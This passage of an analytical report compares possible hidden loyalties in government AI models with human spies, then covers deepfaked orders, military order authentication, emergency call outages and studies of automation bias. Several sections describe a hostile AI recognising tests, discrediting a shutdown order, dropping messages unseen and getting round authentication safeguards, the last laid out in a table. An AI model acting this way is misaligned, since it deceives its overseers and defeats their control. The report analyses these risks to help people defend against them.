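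The difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is mainly how capable the model is. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time were not yet capable enough to scheme for someone in this way but might be in the near future. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgment is now less reassuring.

The favoured party could also be domestic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* gives the example of a model that is "blind" to intelligence incriminating the person it serves. It argues that American agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president's own officials. AI companies also depend on those officials for contracts and export licences, and might try to please them without being asked. The foundation therefore wants Congress to assign testing to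 a body outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office.

The FBI spent years looking in the CIA for a mole who turned out to be Hanssen, one of its own agents, which supports the view that institutions prefer to look for traitors elsewhere. However, the foundation observes that anyone with the access needed to test a model can also use that access to shape it, and this would apply to an auditor working for Congress as well.

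### Where a model is easier to catch

Investigators can do things with a model that they could never do with Montes. They can make copies and test them as often as they like. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of cases, the probability that N random tests all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − q)^N

An AI model can be tested far more often than a human insider. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 cases, about 30,000 tests reduce the chance of never seeing it misbehave to 5 per cent, and a computer can run them quickly. The US Defense Intelligence Agency gave Ana Montes, an analyst who spied for Cuba, one polygraph in her first nine years there.

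They can also give two copies of the model the same evidence, changing only the country's name, and see whether the conclusions differ. Nobody could have asked Montes to assess Cuba's army twice, once without knowing whose it was. After an incident, they can rerun the model on the same inputs, provided the agency kept the records. The inspectors who reconstructed Montes's career reviewed more than 250,000 pages and interviewed 78 people, and still could not be sure they had every relevant document.

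The formula assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Thirty thousand tests will reveal nothing if the model recognises them all, or if none contains the situation that matters. Montes had to request her file to learn how investigators saw her, but developers publish many of their testing methods, and later models can learn about them from their training data.

A misaligned model also has no foreign handler. This makes ordinary espionage harder, since a model on an isolated network may have no way to send secrets out. But it removes most of the evidence that exposed the human spies, such as bank deposits, a file bought in Moscow and intercepted coded messages. Even a model with a secret loyalty might never contact the party it serves. Investigators would have to find the fault in the model's work, and they failed to find one in Montes's work.

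### One model in thousands of posts

Suppose one cleared employee in a thousand is a spy. An agency with 2,000 analysts then has about an 86 per cent chance of employing at least one spy, but practically no chance of employing a hundred. If a single model did all 2,000 jobs and had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile, the agency would have a 99.9 per cent chance of having no spies and a 0.1 per cent chance of having 2,000. The agency with human analysts would still have honest ones who could report a spy, as a colleague reported Montes in 1996.

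Vetting a person relies on their life history. For a top-level clearance, investigators used to cover the previous 10 to 15 years and talk to former employers, then repeat a shorter version every five years. A model may be only a few months old, and it has no neighbours to interview or debts to check. The nearest equivalent to a life history is an auditable record of the model's training data and where that data came from, which Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Such a record could help to establish whether someone tampered with the model, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether training had gone wrong without any tampering.

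Losing life-history checks could matter even though they cleared Montes three times, because the spies who got through show only where vetting failed. Nobody knows how many unsuitable people it turned away or how many potential spies it deterred from applying. The prospect of prison may also deter people, and it has no obvious equivalent for a model, although an agency can withdraw a model without a trial.

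Agencies may want to use AI to monitor AI, since no human staff could read everything that thousands of copies write. This could work if the monitor is a separately trained model with different weaknesses. If it is another copy of the model under suspicion, the agency would repeat the FBI's mistake of assigning Robert Hanssen to find a traitor when he was the traitor himself.

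## Forged orders and impersonated officials

Ames and Montes corrupted reports on their way up to decision-makers. A forger can instead send orders down to soldiers or officials that nobody in authority gave. The evidence is from case reports, and many of the recent ones rely on anonymous officials or on claims by one side in a war. Two older cases are much better documented.

### A uniform and a telephone call

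On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long prison record, put on a Prussian Guards captain's uniform he had assembled from second-hand shops. He stopped four soldiers and a sergeant on their way back to barracks, sent the sergeant away and told the others to follow him. He collected six more men from a shooting range, took them all by train to Köpenick, a town east of Berlin, and occupied the town hall. He arrested the mayor and the treasurer, confiscated 4,002 marks and left a receipt signed with his former prison warden's name.

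The ten soldiers obeyed Voigt only because of his second-hand captain's uniform, yet their obedience seemed to the mayor to confirm his authority. When the mayor asked for a warrant, Voigt reportedly pointed to their bayonets. He had also ordered the local post office to block calls to Berlin for an hour, so nobody could check with the barracks until he had gone. The police caught him ten days later because a former cellmate informed on him.

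Valkyrie was an official plan for the Reserve Army, the troops stationed inside Germany, to restore order if bombing or a revolt by forced labourers caused a breakdown. Officers plotting to overthrow Hitler rewrote it so that the same troops would take over Berlin and arrest the Nazi leadership. On 20 July 1944, a bomb planted by the plotters exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. General Friedrich Fromm, whose approval they needed to issue the orders, telephoned the headquarters, learned that Hitler was alive and refused. The plotters locked him up and sent the orders anyway, along with the false news that Hitler was dead. Units received a plan they already knew, from the right office and over the army's own teleprinters.

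Major Otto Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, began sealing off the government quarter as instructed. But when he went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, whom the plotters wanted arrested, Goebbels put him on the telephone with Hitler. Hitler asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer did, and turned his battalion against the plotters. The coup collapsed that night.

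The call persuaded Remer because he knew Hitler's voice and because the line bypassed the plotters, who had failed to cut off Hitler's headquarters. Software can now copy a voice, so only the separate line would still be good evidence, and only if the recipient trusted whoever placed the call.

### From a fake surrender to a fake prime minister

A deepfake is a recording or live image that AI has fabricated or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. The first well-known attempt to use one as a military order came on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers altered the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 to show a false call to surrender attributed to President Volodymyr Zelensky. A deepfake video of him repeating the message appeared on a hacked website and on the messaging service Telegram. The video ran for about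 a minute, according to RallyPoint.

DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) describes how Zelensky filmed a denial the same day and Ukrainians mocked the video's poor picture and sound. A Ukrainian government centre had already warned people, in a Facebook post quoted by IFLScience, to expect a fake surrender almost impossible to distinguish from a real one. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that pro-Kremlin channels later admitted the video was fake but boasted that some Ukrainian troops had surrendered because of it. The channels had an obvious reason to exaggerate. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast". That quick reply depended on Zelensky still having working communications.

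In September 2024 someone emailed the office of Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to arrange a Zoom call with Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The Senate's security office said that the man on the screen looked and sounded as Kuleba had in Cardin's past encounters with him (AI Incident Database's *US senator targeted by deepfake caller posing as Ukrainian diplomat*, 2024). Cardin became suspicious because the caller asked about the coming election and then about missiles, adding "I need to know your answer" (Punchbowl News' *Special Edition*). Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, which told him it was a deepfake (GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*).

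The real Kuleba told reporters he was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were responsible, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Nobody has reported any damage. But Cardin knew Kuleba and still accepted the image and voice as his, and a more patient impostor who stuck to ordinary business might have kept him talking much longer.

In mid-June 2025 an impostor imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used Signal and left voicemails, according to The Star's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). The State Department warned its embassies on 3 July, more than two weeks later. Lee (2025) reports in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that one official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Goldman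 (2025) found no public evidence that they had worked. How anyone recognised them as fake has not been made public. Earlier that year someone had impersonated the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, apparently after obtaining the contacts from her personal phone. Lee reports that those calls did not come from her number, so calling the number already on file would have exposed them.

These impostors wanted information, or perhaps to embarrass their targets. Fakes of military commanders have come closer to giving orders. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a Russian Telegram channel published a fake video of General Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, accusing Zelensky of murdering the general's assistant, who had just been killed by an explosive among his birthday presents. The fake general told soldiers to disobey their commanders and "enter Kyiv", according to StopFake.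 In a second video less than six hours later, he complained that the media had predictably dismissed his appeal as a deepfake (Kyiv Post). Myth Detector found another on 12 and 13 November in which he told troops to leave their trenches.

The Ukrainian military advised checking whether a video appeared on an official source, RBC-Ukraine reported. This check also exposed a forged order to withdraw from the town of Avdiivka. Ukrinform's *Fake video* notes that the order was missing from the president's website and social media pages, and that the forgers had put new audio on an address from 31 October 2023. No unit is known to have obeyed either forgery. But the Avdiivka order was plausible, because Ukraine did withdraw from the town in February 2024.

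Similar fakes appeared elsewhere in 2026. In March the Indian government said a video of a retired army chief was fake (News On AIR, *Government refutes deepfake video falsely attributing statements to former Army Chief*, 2026). In June Nigeria's defence headquarters said the same of a video of its two most senior officers (OECD, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership*, 2026). Both videos circulated on social media and seem to have been aimed at the public. In August fakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender drew about 130,000 views in two weeks (gen-ai.news, *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, 2026), though the view count does not show whether anyone believed them.

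The forgery of 2026 with the clearest effect was a fraud in Singapore. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes how a businessman received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the secretary to the cabinet, inviting him to a confidential meeting about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. On Zoom he saw what appeared to be the prime minister, the president, Canada's foreign minister and several financial officials. The fake prime minister thanked him for attending. A supposed lawyer then contacted him separately and persuaded him to transfer S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), which disappeared.

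The video had several flaws. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists lips out of sync with the speech, a distorted background, and all the voices coming from one account. But the victim had other reasons to believe what he saw. The officials on the screen vouched for one another, as Voigt's soldiers had vouched for him. The scammers also asked the victim to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). The agreement discouraged him from asking anyone else, much as Voigt's order to the post office had prevented calls to Berlin.

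American prosecutors allege a larger fraud of the same kind. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) describes an indictment accusing three men of taking about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. In Mexico, police arrested a former state treasurer on suspicion of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency (Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026)). No court has yet tested either set of allegations. If the Mexican allegations are true, criminals seeking money have already used cloned voices to get senior officials to act.

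The most serious military case of the year involves false reports rather than forged orders. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes Russian sources using AI-altered videos to claim ground that Russia has not taken. Some of this footage may be meant for Russian commanders. The Russian command reportedly removed a regiment commander for presenting such videos as proof of advances that never happened (NV, *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*, 2026). This account comes from one military analyst, and it is unknown how long the fakes deceived anyone. If it is true, the forger was a real officer using a genuine information channel, so checking his identity would not have exposed the fakes.

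### Why most known forgeries failed

Apart from the frauds, nearly all the forgeries in the public record failed. But as with spies, the record mostly contains the ones that somebody caught. A diplomat who never learns that they spoke to an impostor will not report it, and a government that does find out may keep it secret.

Suppose 30 forgeries in every 100 succeed. If half of the failures become public but only one success in 20 does, the public will hear of 35 failures and 1.5 successes. A method that works 30 per cent of the time will then appear to work about 4 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Fraud is a partial exception because the victim eventually notices that the money has gone, which may be why most of the known successes involve money.

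### How armed forces authenticate an order

Armed forces do not normally accept an order because the voice sounds right. They ask the sender for something a forger should not have.

The simplest way to authenticate an order is a code table that sender and receiver both hold and replace often. A radio operator who receives an order reads out a challenge, and the sender must give the matching reply from the table. If the reply is a single letter, a forger who imitates a commander's voice perfectly still has only a 1 in 26 chance of guessing it. Three challenges in a row reduce the chance to 1 in 26³, or 1 in 17,576.

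Nuclear orders need more protection. The American president carries a card of codes to identify himself to the military's command centre. Missile crews then compare a code in the launch message with sealed authenticators, the matching codes kept in a locked safe. Under the two-person rule, two officers must agree that the message is valid and act together to launch.

Digital signatures do a similar job for computer messages. The sender has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have:

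signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

If anyone changes a word of a signed message, the signature check fails. A forger without the private key can't produce a valid signature as long as the mathematics behind the scheme holds. Dates and serial numbers inside the signed message stop anyone from passing off an old order as new.

The last method is the out-of-band check, confirming a message by a different route from the one it arrived on. In a call-back, the recipient hangs up and calls a number she already had. Ukrinform's *Чужий у формі свого* (roughly "A stranger in our uniform", 2026), a Ukrainian guide for soldiers, also recommends agreeing on a code word beforehand.

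An AI inside the network has advantages that an outside forger lacks, but they do not defeat every safeguard.

| Safeguard | What an AI inside the network could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code table | Read a table stored on a computer | Reliably guess replies from a paper table it has never seen |
| Two-person rule | Show both people the same false information | Act as the second person |
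| Sealed authenticators | Copy the codes where a computer produces them, or block the launch message | Read codes inside a safe |
| Digital signature | Change the text before signing or after checking, or use a key stored within its reach | Sign with a key on a separate device it cannot operate |
| Call-back | Redirect calls on a network it controls and imitate the voice | Impersonate someone the recipient meets in person |

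The most reliable safeguards use paper, locks and people in the same room. These are slow, so a headquarters that wants 1,000 targeting decisions an hour will be tempted to automate the safeguards. But if an AI agent signs orders on a commander's behalf, the signature shows only that the agent had access to the key.

Authentication also fails if people explain away a failed check. In 1942 German intelligence captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator working for the British in the Netherlands, and made him keep transmitting. He left out the security check that was supposed to show he was free. His handlers in London overlooked the omission and then dropped about 50 agents into German hands.

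Even perfect authentication establishes only who sent an order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training to serve on a missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. The same problem arises when the president is sane but has been misled. If a hostile AI convinces a real commander that an attack is under way, he will send the order himself, with the right codes and a valid signature, and it will pass every test in the table. During Valkyrie, units could confirm that their orders came from army headquarters, but this did not tell them whether Hitler was dead, which they needed to know.

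### How well people and software spot fakes

If procedures fail, recipients have to rely on their own eyes and ears, which are unreliable. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. It found that people told real from fake correctly 55.5 per cent of the time, with a margin of error that included the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For voices, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

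An officer who has worked with a general for years should do better than volunteers listening to strangers. But Cardin's experience suggests that familiarity offers limited protection, and the technology has improved since these studies.

Software detectors often do well on the fakes they were trained on and much worse on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated on social media in 2024. The main performance score for openly available detectors was 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. *ROTC students are helping the military defend against AI deepfakes* (Seck, 2025) describes a laboratory at Syracuse University that is building tools for users including the US military.

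Even a good detector of forged orders could disrupt a command system, because forgeries are so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of forged orders and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine ones, and there is one forgery for every 10,000 genuine orders. Officers who hold back every flagged order will then delay about 200 genuine orders to stop one fake. It makes more sense to base checks on an order's consequences, and to require a call-back for anything drastic, however authentic it looks.

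### When nobody believes a genuine order

Distrust of recordings can also be dangerous. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo of Gabon disappeared from public view after a stroke. The government released a New Year address in which he looked oddly stiff, and opponents suggested it was a deepfake. A week later soldiers seized the national radio station and said the address had strengthened doubts about his ability to govern. Their coup failed within hours. Later forensic tests found no clear sign of manipulation, and Bongo returned to public life. The soldiers had other grievances, so the video was at most part of the cause.

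Genuine recordings are also easier to deny now. After a compromising telephone call became public, the Russian music producer Iosif Prigozhin claimed that AI had faked his voice, according to Sounding Out!, a blog about sound. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit to liars the "liar's dividend". People can also doubt truthful denials of fakes. In 2022 some Russian commenters speculated that Zelensky had really posted the surrender video and then changed his mind, according to DFRLab.

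Fake material may do harm in a crisis even if it only causes confusion. In late October 2026, altered photographs exaggerated North Korean military activity near the border with South Korea. Park (2026), in *AI deepfakes of North Korean troops expose South Korea's crisis response risks*, worries that such images could spread before the authorities establish what happened. Commanders who have seen a dozen false alarms in a week may hesitate to act on a true report.

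A hostile AI might find it easier to discredit genuine orders than to forge them, because a forged order has to pass authentication. It could send obvious fakes until units begin to doubt every order, or it could mark a real order as suspicious. It would have the most reason to discredit an order to switch it off. Such an order would probably be sudden and unusual, and would interrupt important work. Security training teaches people to treat all of these as warning signs.

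Officials could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how a shutdown order will arrive, for example by courier with a sealed code. They could also let units carry out reversible orders at once and confirm them afterwards, but require confirmation before irreversible ones. Remer followed something like this rule by accident when he closed the streets around the ministries on the plotters' orders but spoke to Hitler before arresting anyone. A forger could exploit the rule by sending false orders to stand down, which seem reversible but could still lose a battle.

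## Failures of emergency call and dispatch systems

A hostile AI that could make true messages disappear would not need to forge orders. Emergency services lose messages by accident fairly often, and regulators investigate these losses in detail because people can die as a result. Even an outage, which should be easy to notice, can go undetected for hours. In September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus took about 13 hours to discover that most emergency calls in part of its network were failing.

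### From the phone to the crew

When someone dials 911 in the United States, 999 in Britain or 000 ("Triple Zero") in Australia, a mobile or landline network carries the call to a special router, which looks up the caller's location in a database and selects the call centre for that area. A call-taker types the details into dispatch software, which helps choose a vehicle and sends the job to a screen in the cab or a printer at the station. In Australia, operators at Telstra, the country's largest phone company, answer every Triple Zero call first and transfer it to the right state service.

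The equipment that routes American emergency calls used to sit in telephone exchanges near the caller. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the American telecoms regulator, the FCC, describes how routing became centralised as suppliers moved to internet technology. By 2014 an emergency call within Washington state could travel to Colorado or Florida and back. One supplier, Intrado, provided some part of the service to more than 3,000 of the country's roughly 6,000 call centres. Centralising the routing saved money, but it meant that one fault could stop calls from reaching centres in several states.

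Emergency call systems have failed repeatedly. In September 2020, emergency lines failed for more than an hour in towns across 14 US states, and sources told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that the trouble involved two large suppliers, Intrado and Lumen. In June 2026, several states simultaneously lost the service that locates callers. Arizona received as many as 2,000 calls during the hour and a half that the service was down there, according to KJZZ's *Hobbs' office says 911 call issue in Arizona is fully resolved* (2026).

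### How five systems failed

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service switched to software that chose which ambulance to send in most cases. It relied on accurate records of where every vehicle was and whether it was free. Radio black spots and wrongly pressed buttons introduced errors into these records, so the software sent two ambulances to one patient, or a distant ambulance when a nearer one was available. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, which slowed the service further. At the peak, emergency calls rang for an average of about 10 minutes before anyone answered.

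The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the computer worked as its designers intended during the first failure. But managers had removed the paper records and told staff to keep radio conversation to a minimum, which left staff without the means to correct errors. The design practically required these restrictions, because the computer would work less well if staff tried to "question or second guess the system". Staff returned to printed slips the afternoon after the failure began. On 4 November the software crashed because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory with every dispatch. The standby computer did not take over, and nobody had tested whether it would. *Safety failure*, an article on medical computing, repeats the belief that about 20 people died because of these failures, but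 the inquiry noted that no coroner had blamed a death on a late ambulance.

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, emergency calls to 81 centres in seven American states stopped getting through because a software counter had reached its limit. Intrado's hub in Colorado assigned a number to each call bound for an older type of call centre, and the software had a preset maximum of 40 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying*. Engineers took six hours to switch to Intrado's second hub, in Miami, after which service returned almost immediately.

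On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the security program that protects its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike said the computers crashed because the update called for 21 pieces of input and the program supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Alaska's state troopers reported that many 911 centres were not working, and Phoenix dispatched police manually. A centre's main and backup computers can run the same security program, so one faulty update can disable both.

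Optus engineers made at least 10 mistakes during a routine upgrade after midnight on 18 September 2025, according to an independent review Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott, a business executive. RNZ reports that Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls took another path, but emergency calls did not. News reports have linked two deaths to the outage. The Australian regulator is suing Optus over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 (ACMA (2026)).

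A larger Australian outage followed on 8 July 2026, when Telstra restarted a server that synchronises its network's clocks. The server came back with a date in 2006, and the wrong date spread. Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, told senators that about 45 per cent of mobile calls and data sessions were failing at the peak (*Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*). Country News' *Warnings ignored over $30k part that crippled Telstra* reports that the supplier first warned of the flaw in 2020. Telstra's technicians had judged that it didn't affect them, but they were wrong because a colleague had changed the server's set-up without recording it (Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million user outage*).

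| Failure | Reach | Lasted | Emergency calls that failed | First noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, October 1992 | 6.8 million residents | About 30 hours | Unknown | By staff and callers, the same day |
| US, April 2014 | 11.3 million people | 6 hours | More than 6,600 | By call centres, after about an hour |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | Unknown | By users, at once |
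| Optus, September 2025 | Three states and territories, and part of a fourth | Almost 14 hours | 455 of 605 | By Optus, after about 13 hours |
| Telstra, July 2026 | 8.8 million customers | 32 hours, including a second fault | 611 of 59,932, some of which other networks then carried | By Telstra, after 90 minutes |

### Why it took so long to notice

Intrado's hub raised thousands of alarms one night in 2014, but its software graded them as minor by default and grouped them into a summary. Because of that grade, calls did not switch to Miami automatically, as they would have for a serious alarm. An unrelated outage in Oregon the same night sent engineers looking in the wrong place for hours.

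The call centres had a different difficulty, because a failed emergency line looks like a night with few calls. In part of northern California, no call centre noticed the outage, and officials there learned of it months later when FCC investigators phoned them.

Some arithmetic shows how well a failure can hide in a large total. If a monitor normally sees λ (lambda) calls an hour, chance alone will typically move the count by about √λ, so a gap stands out only if

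z = missing calls per hour / √λ

is well above 1, and preferably above 3. Optus lost about 33 emergency calls an hour. Telstra's figures for July 2026 suggest a national total of around 1,850 an hour, which gives a z of about 0.8. Telstra's operators, who did not spot the Optus outage, could hardly have seen it in their own totals. But Optus's emergency traffic in the affected area was only about 43 calls an hour, which gives a z of about 5. Somebody counting those calls separately could have noticed within an hour, at least during the day.

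Optus staff received early alerts but gave them only cursory attention, according to Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*. When Optus told Telstra about the outage that afternoon, it first estimated that about 10 calls were affected (iTnews, *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*). Spot checks can also mislead. Telstra's own test calls to Triple Zero succeeded on the morning of 8 July 2026, and engineers did not find the fault that was stopping some real calls until late that afternoon.

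The best detection in any of these cases came from comparing two counts. In 2014, TCS was telling the cable company Comcast where to route each emergency call, and it normally saw the call centre look up the caller's address a moment later. That night, requests kept arriving without the matching look-ups, which set off an alarm at TCS. The two companies then sent Comcast's calls to a staffed backup centre. Intrado later added a similar alarm, based on the share of calls that get through. Such a check could catch a hostile AI that drops messages, but only if the AI doesn't produce both counts.

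### AI in the control room

Call centres are now adding AI at several points in this chain. The most carefully tested use is triage, or deciding how urgent a call is. In Copenhagen, Stig Blomberg and colleagues (2019) ran software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls. It recognised 84 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 73 per cent for the dispatchers, but only about one in five of its alarms was correct. In a randomised trial they published in 2021, dispatchers who received the software's alerts recognised 93 per cent of the arrests it had flagged, compared with 91 per cent for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dispatchers may have learned to discount the alerts, about seven in eight of which were false. That would limit the harm a corrupted triage model could do by raising false alarms, but not the harm it could do by failing to flag real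 emergencies.

Emergency call centres have started by using AI voice agents on their non-emergency lines. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that more than a dozen American centres used one from the start-up Aurelian, including the centre in Snohomish County, Washington, which the 2014 outage had affected. The number is probably much higher now. These lines also serve as a backup when the emergency number fails. During the Arizona outage of June 2026, the Pima County sheriff told people to ring a non-emergency number. A county that used AI to answer that number would depend on the AI during such an outage.

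Transcription and translation seem to have spread further. Prepared, a company that sells both, has claimed about 1,000 agencies as customers, though some may not use its AI. In 2025 Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras, agreed to buy both Prepared and its competitor Carbyne, so the supply of these tools may become as concentrated as that of call routing. Published error rates for live emergency translation are hard to find. The nearest evidence is a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions, in which Google Translate preserved the meaning 94 per cent of the time in Spanish but only 55 per cent in Armenian. Software has improved a great deal since then, but call-takers still can't judge whether a translation is accurate if they don't speak the caller's language.

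AI also reports emergencies itself. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that only about 9 per cent of 50,176 alerts from a gunshot-detection system led police to evidence of a gun crime, though some real shots leave no evidence. In the winter of 2022–23, iPhones at Colorado ski resorts repeatedly called 911 because their crash detectors registered skiers' falls as car accidents.

### What kept calls moving

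London's ambulance service was able to fall back on paper when its dispatch software failed, though paper was slower. The old manual process was supposed to take no more than three minutes from call to dispatch, while the software promised less than one in simple cases. When the system crashed on 4 November 1992, staff replayed the recordings of calls to make sure they had missed none, then continued by hand. It was a little after two in the morning, so there were few calls to handle. Staff used pen and paper again for nearly five hours on New Year's Day 2017. By then the service received 1.6 million calls a year, or about 4,400 a day, according to London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017). That is roughly twice the load of 1992, so the same paper system would have to handle twice as many slips.

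Neighbouring centres were less help in 2014 because many of them depended on the same hub. In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, only 792 of 6,410 emergency calls (12 per cent) got through.

Rival phone networks are a more independent backup, and Australian phones are supposed to switch to one when their own network fails. In the Optus outage, only 66 calls got through this way, and another 84 by a different Optus path (TelSoc). Ordinary calls still worked, so the phones probably detected no fault that would make them switch. Rules in force since November 2025 require phone companies to ensure that other networks can carry emergency calls during an outage (DITRDCSA). In July 2026, rival networks carried about 3,200 more of Telstra customers' emergency calls than usual. Telstra also automatically started a welfare check for each failed call, which seems a good safeguard for calls that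 a backup misses.

Warnings between organisations have repeatedly failed because of wrong or outdated email addresses. In 2014, mass emails to Washington's call centres went to wrong addresses. In March 2024, when Telstra's transfers to state emergency services failed, a wrong email address also hampered its fallback (iTnews' *Telstra explains why Triple Zero transfers failed*). In 2025, Optus mistyped Telstra's address and sent its government notice to a mailbox that had gone out of use a week earlier (SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*). People rarely check a contact list they use only in emergencies unless they are made to practise with it. Pennsylvania avoided the problem during a 2025 outage by sending an alert to phones across the state, telling people to contact their county's centre (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro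 Administration Announces Statewide 911 Outage Has Been Resolved*).

In response to such failures, the FCC (2026) adopted stricter reliability rules for internet-based 911 networks in June. In September an Australian Senate inquiry asked the government to consider taking the Triple Zero emergency call service away from Telstra (The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*). A public operator might well be more accountable, but Australia would still depend on a single operator.

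### Accidents and attackers

Accidental failures happen at random times, or at night, when demand is low and engineers do risky maintenance. One forced London's staff to fall back on paper on New Year's Day 2017, but an attacker could choose such a busy day on purpose, or wait for the hour after a bombing.

Unlike an accident, a saboteur can also target the backup deliberately. After the 2014 outage, Intrado raised the counter's limit in Miami as well as in Colorado, which suggests that the backup had the same flaw but had counted fewer calls. A saboteur who knew about the limit could have used up both counters, and could have staged something like the Oregon outage to keep the engineers busy. A saboteur can also adapt to the repair. After Telstra's engineers isolated the faulty server, the wrong date did not spread by another route, but an attacker could have looked for one.

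Known attacks on emergency systems provide only a little more evidence of how long a failure can go unnoticed. In March 2018, ransomware disabled Baltimore's dispatch software for about 17 hours, and staff relayed call details by hand. Criminals who want a ransom need their victims to notice the attack, so the accidental outages are better evidence. Even these probably understate how long a failure could go unnoticed if someone were trying to hide it.

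People who need an ambulance ring again when it doesn't come, which gives emergency services a protection that a missile-warning centre lacks. In London those calls made the congestion worse, but they also made the failure obvious. Customers also rang Optus on the morning of its outage, but the staff who took the calls did not pass the warning on. A hostile AI that answered both the emergency line and the complaints line could ensure that no such warning was passed on.

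## Experiments on whether people and audits catch misleading AI

The historical record includes only the spies and forged orders that somebody caught. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the deception themselves. They can give people wrong advice from an AI system, or train a hidden aim into a model, and count how often anyone notices. These experiments lose some realism because the planted deceptions are usually simpler than anything a capable adversary would try.

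### People checking an AI's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then got a recommendation from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

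People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate was about 20 per cent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The survey dates from 2022, when most participants had probably never used a chatbot. They were also barely better than guessing at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without a time limit, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. People who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, so these results may not apply to trained observers.

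In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong AI advice were counted, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

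The cadets' training may explain the gap, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials implies that this figure includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's and so had nothing to change, which means it may not show that people trust AI too little.

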